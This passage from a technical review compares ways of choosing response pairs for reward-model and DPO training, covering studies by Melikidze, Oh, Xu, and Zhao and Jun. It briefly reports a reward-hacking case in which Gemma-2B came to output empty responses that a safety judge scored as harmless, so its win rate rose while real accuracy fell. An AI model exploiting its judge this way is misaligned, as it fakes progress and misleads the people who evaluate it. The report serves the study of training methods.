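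A reward model needs more than a large gap. The existing method mentioned earlier, which here always paired Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, produced the highest gain after DPO (+0.137) but only +0.100 for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. A reward model trained on these pairs could do well by recognising the small model's style, which would not help it detect other models' mistakes.

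The benefit of large gaps also depends on the training algorithm. DRTS beat random pairs by 0.081 with DPO, but by only 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. The SimPO lead is no larger than the variation between training runs. Random pairs with SimPO gained 0.166, more than any selection rule achieved with DPO. A team using DPO on random pairs might therefore gain more by changing the algorithm than by changing how it chooses pairs.

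### Where softmax selection would probably have come

Melikidze and colleagues did not test softmax selection, so what follows is an inference. At a low temperature, softmax would usually pick two strong answers from the large models in this pool, as double Thompson sampling did. It would probably have the same fault, and it would lack the ensemble's chance of trying an uncertain response.

Raising the temperature would add weaker opponents, but it would also move the results closer to those of random pairs. Fixing the top response and drawing its opponent at random might not help either. The closest rule to this in the study is the original UltraFeedback procedure, which takes four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. It gained 0.287 for reward models and 0.036 after DPO, about the same as random pairs.

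Softmax selection could produce pairs with a large score gap by drawing one response as usual and the other from a softmax of the negative scores, which favours low scores. This would need no ensemble. Melikidze and colleagues do not report testing this rule, but the success of pairing the best response with the worst suggests it could work well for DPO.

### Random pairs in online DPO

Oh and colleagues studied four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The model in training wrote several responses to each prompt, a judge labelled the selected pairs, and DPO updated the model before the next round. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and the judges ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5.

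Their active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest policy entropy, estimated from how improbable the model's own responses are. Among these prompts' responses, it then keeps the pairs with the largest margin in implicit reward. In DPO, a response's implicit reward measures how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was.

Neither step of this rule measures epistemic uncertainty, although Oh and colleagues call the rule uncertainty-based. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems would do, even if the model can predict exactly what raters like. The entropy formula as printed also sums the improbability of every word, so it favours prompts with long answers. The margin is a point estimate, and a large margin means the model already predicts a clear winner. If the judge agrees, training on the label with DPO barely changes the model. The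 study is therefore evidence against this rule, not against infomax or double Thompson sampling. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule.

They conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but in some settings it did worse than random selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. These included all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family, where it led by 3 to 19 percentage points.

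Win rates can be badly misleading here, though. In one run with a safety-focused reward model as judge, Gemma-2B's responses initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%, presumably because the judge treated empty responses as harmless. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

These benchmarks provide the best evidence for the active rule. On harmlessness prompts with that judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with random pairs and almost none with active selection. The average covers three runs and has a standard deviation of 15.9, which fits one run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed. If active selection had the same one-in-three risk of collapse, there would still be a 30% chance that none of its three runs collapsed. Random selection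 also did badly with the weak judge, so the pattern isn't just one unlucky run. But active selection also had collapses on the UltraFeedback prompts. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the weak judge, it lost 9.4 points on average, while random selection gained 1.1.

Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge provides cheap labels. It matters less with human raters, since three more minutes on one graphics processor would probably cost less than one human label at $1 or more.

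A similar rule did better on mathematics in *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026). On grade-school problems, one model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 34.6% after four rounds with random pairs, to 36.6% with pairs selected by entropy, and to 39.4% with pairs selected by entropy combined with the model's certainty about its preference. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, and Xu and colleagues used reliable labels, so a label can correct a confident preference for a wrong answer, and an empty response can't win.

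### Why these results differ from the favourable ones

The studies differ in at least three ways that affect which pairs are useful.

| Study | Source of the candidates | What learns from the labels | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | One small, fixed model | The reward model used for selection | Rater's preference for the best of 100 |
| Asghari and colleagues | The model in training | The reward model and the language model | Win rate against the base model |
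| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | A new reward model, or a language model through DPO | Public benchmarks |
| Oh and colleagues | The model in training | The language model, through DPO | Win rate and general benchmarks |

With 100 responses from one small model, good answers are relatively scarce, and double Thompson sampling uses its labels to find them. With 30 models, strong answers are easy to find because the large models write them for most prompts. Random pairs also do better in this mixed pool because the two responses already differ by nearly one point on average. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS after DPO fell from +0.112 to +0.017. With five large and five small models, the gain was +0.090. A team that samples all its candidates from one model may have no really weak response to pair with a strong one.

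The varied pool also explains infomax's uneven results. Infomax mostly chose small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict, so even its preferred responses scored only 3.67 on average. A reward model can learn from comparing two poor answers, but DPO also makes the preferred answer more likely. Geng and colleagues found that DPO works only if the preferred answer is not much worse than what the model already writes.

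Melikidze and colleagues used one model's uncertainty to choose training data for a new model, which the 2024 experiment did not do. A label that resolves a disagreement within the ensemble may be one the new model could already predict, or it may not reduce the new model's own uncertainty.

The results also depend on the test. Picking the best of 100 responses requires fine distinctions among good answers, and double Thompson sampling collects pairs that show these distinctions. RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model can recognise factual errors and unsafe answers, and a model trained almost entirely on pairs of strong answers has seen few of either.

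These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies changes one factor at a time. A useful check would be to train reward models on the data that Melikidze and colleagues collected and have each model pick the best of the 30 responses. Double Thompson sampling might do much better on that test than on RewardBench 2.

### A goal for which near-ties are the right choice

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with a fixed collection of response pairs and want a reward model that correctly predicts the preferred response in every pair. The model only has to get the sign of each reward gap right, not its size. This goal leads to the opposite choice from DRTS.

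For this goal, a wide confidence interval isn't necessarily a problem. If a score difference lies somewhere between 1 and 5, the winner is settled. If it lies between −0.1 and 0.3, the winner is still unknown even though the interval is much narrower. Their simpler rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{width} - |\text{estimated difference}|,$$

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of its interval. A negative value means that the interval excludes zero.

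For the four candidates, with a width of two standard errors, this rule first compares B and C, as infomax does. Once C's standard error has fallen to 0.1, only the pair A and B has a positive value, so it gets all the labels until its winner is clear. DRTS and DeltaUCB would then compare A and D, which is no longer useful to someone who wants a correct ranking. However, DPO may gain little from more labels on A and B.

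The number of labels needed depends on how close the pairs are. Let $z$ be the difference between two responses' features and $\theta^\star$ the true weights, so that $z^\top\theta^\star$ is the true score difference. If $\lambda$ gives each pair's share of the labels and $H(\lambda)$ is the average Fisher information per label, the difficulty of the problem is

$$\rho^\star = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^\star)^2}.$$

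The numerator is the variance of the estimated difference, scaled to one label. $\rho^\star$ is roughly the number of labels needed, with the best allocation across pairs, to make the standard error of the hardest pair as small as its true difference. Zhao and Jun prove that a more elaborate version of their method needs a number of labels proportional to $\rho^\star$, apart from logarithmic factors and the labels used in a warm-up. They call this bound instance-dependent because it reflects the actual pairs, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. They also prove a lower bound for any method that must be reliable on every such problem. If no true difference exceeds five points, $\rho^\star$ is at most about 19 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound.

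For example, suppose there are $d$ pairs with unrelated features, where one pair has a difference of $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of one point. A rule that makes all the intervals equally narrow needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps labelling pairs whose winners are already clear. The simpler rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and a smallest difference of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

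The elaborate version is impractical as written because its warm-up would require more than four million labels for 15 features, 100 pairs and a 5% chance of failure. Zhao and Jun ran a simulation of that size using a practical version with a warm-up of 75 labels. They made 40 of the 100 pairs near-ties that all depended on the same combination of features. A common rule that always picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference concentrated on these pairs and did far worse than the other methods, because it learned too little about the remaining features.

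They tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a linear reward model on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 random splits of the data, reward models trained on the pairs it selected predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on random pairs or on pairs selected by four other active methods. The trained models also picked the best of eight responses to new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks made under the simpler rule higher on average than those made under every alternative, although some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.
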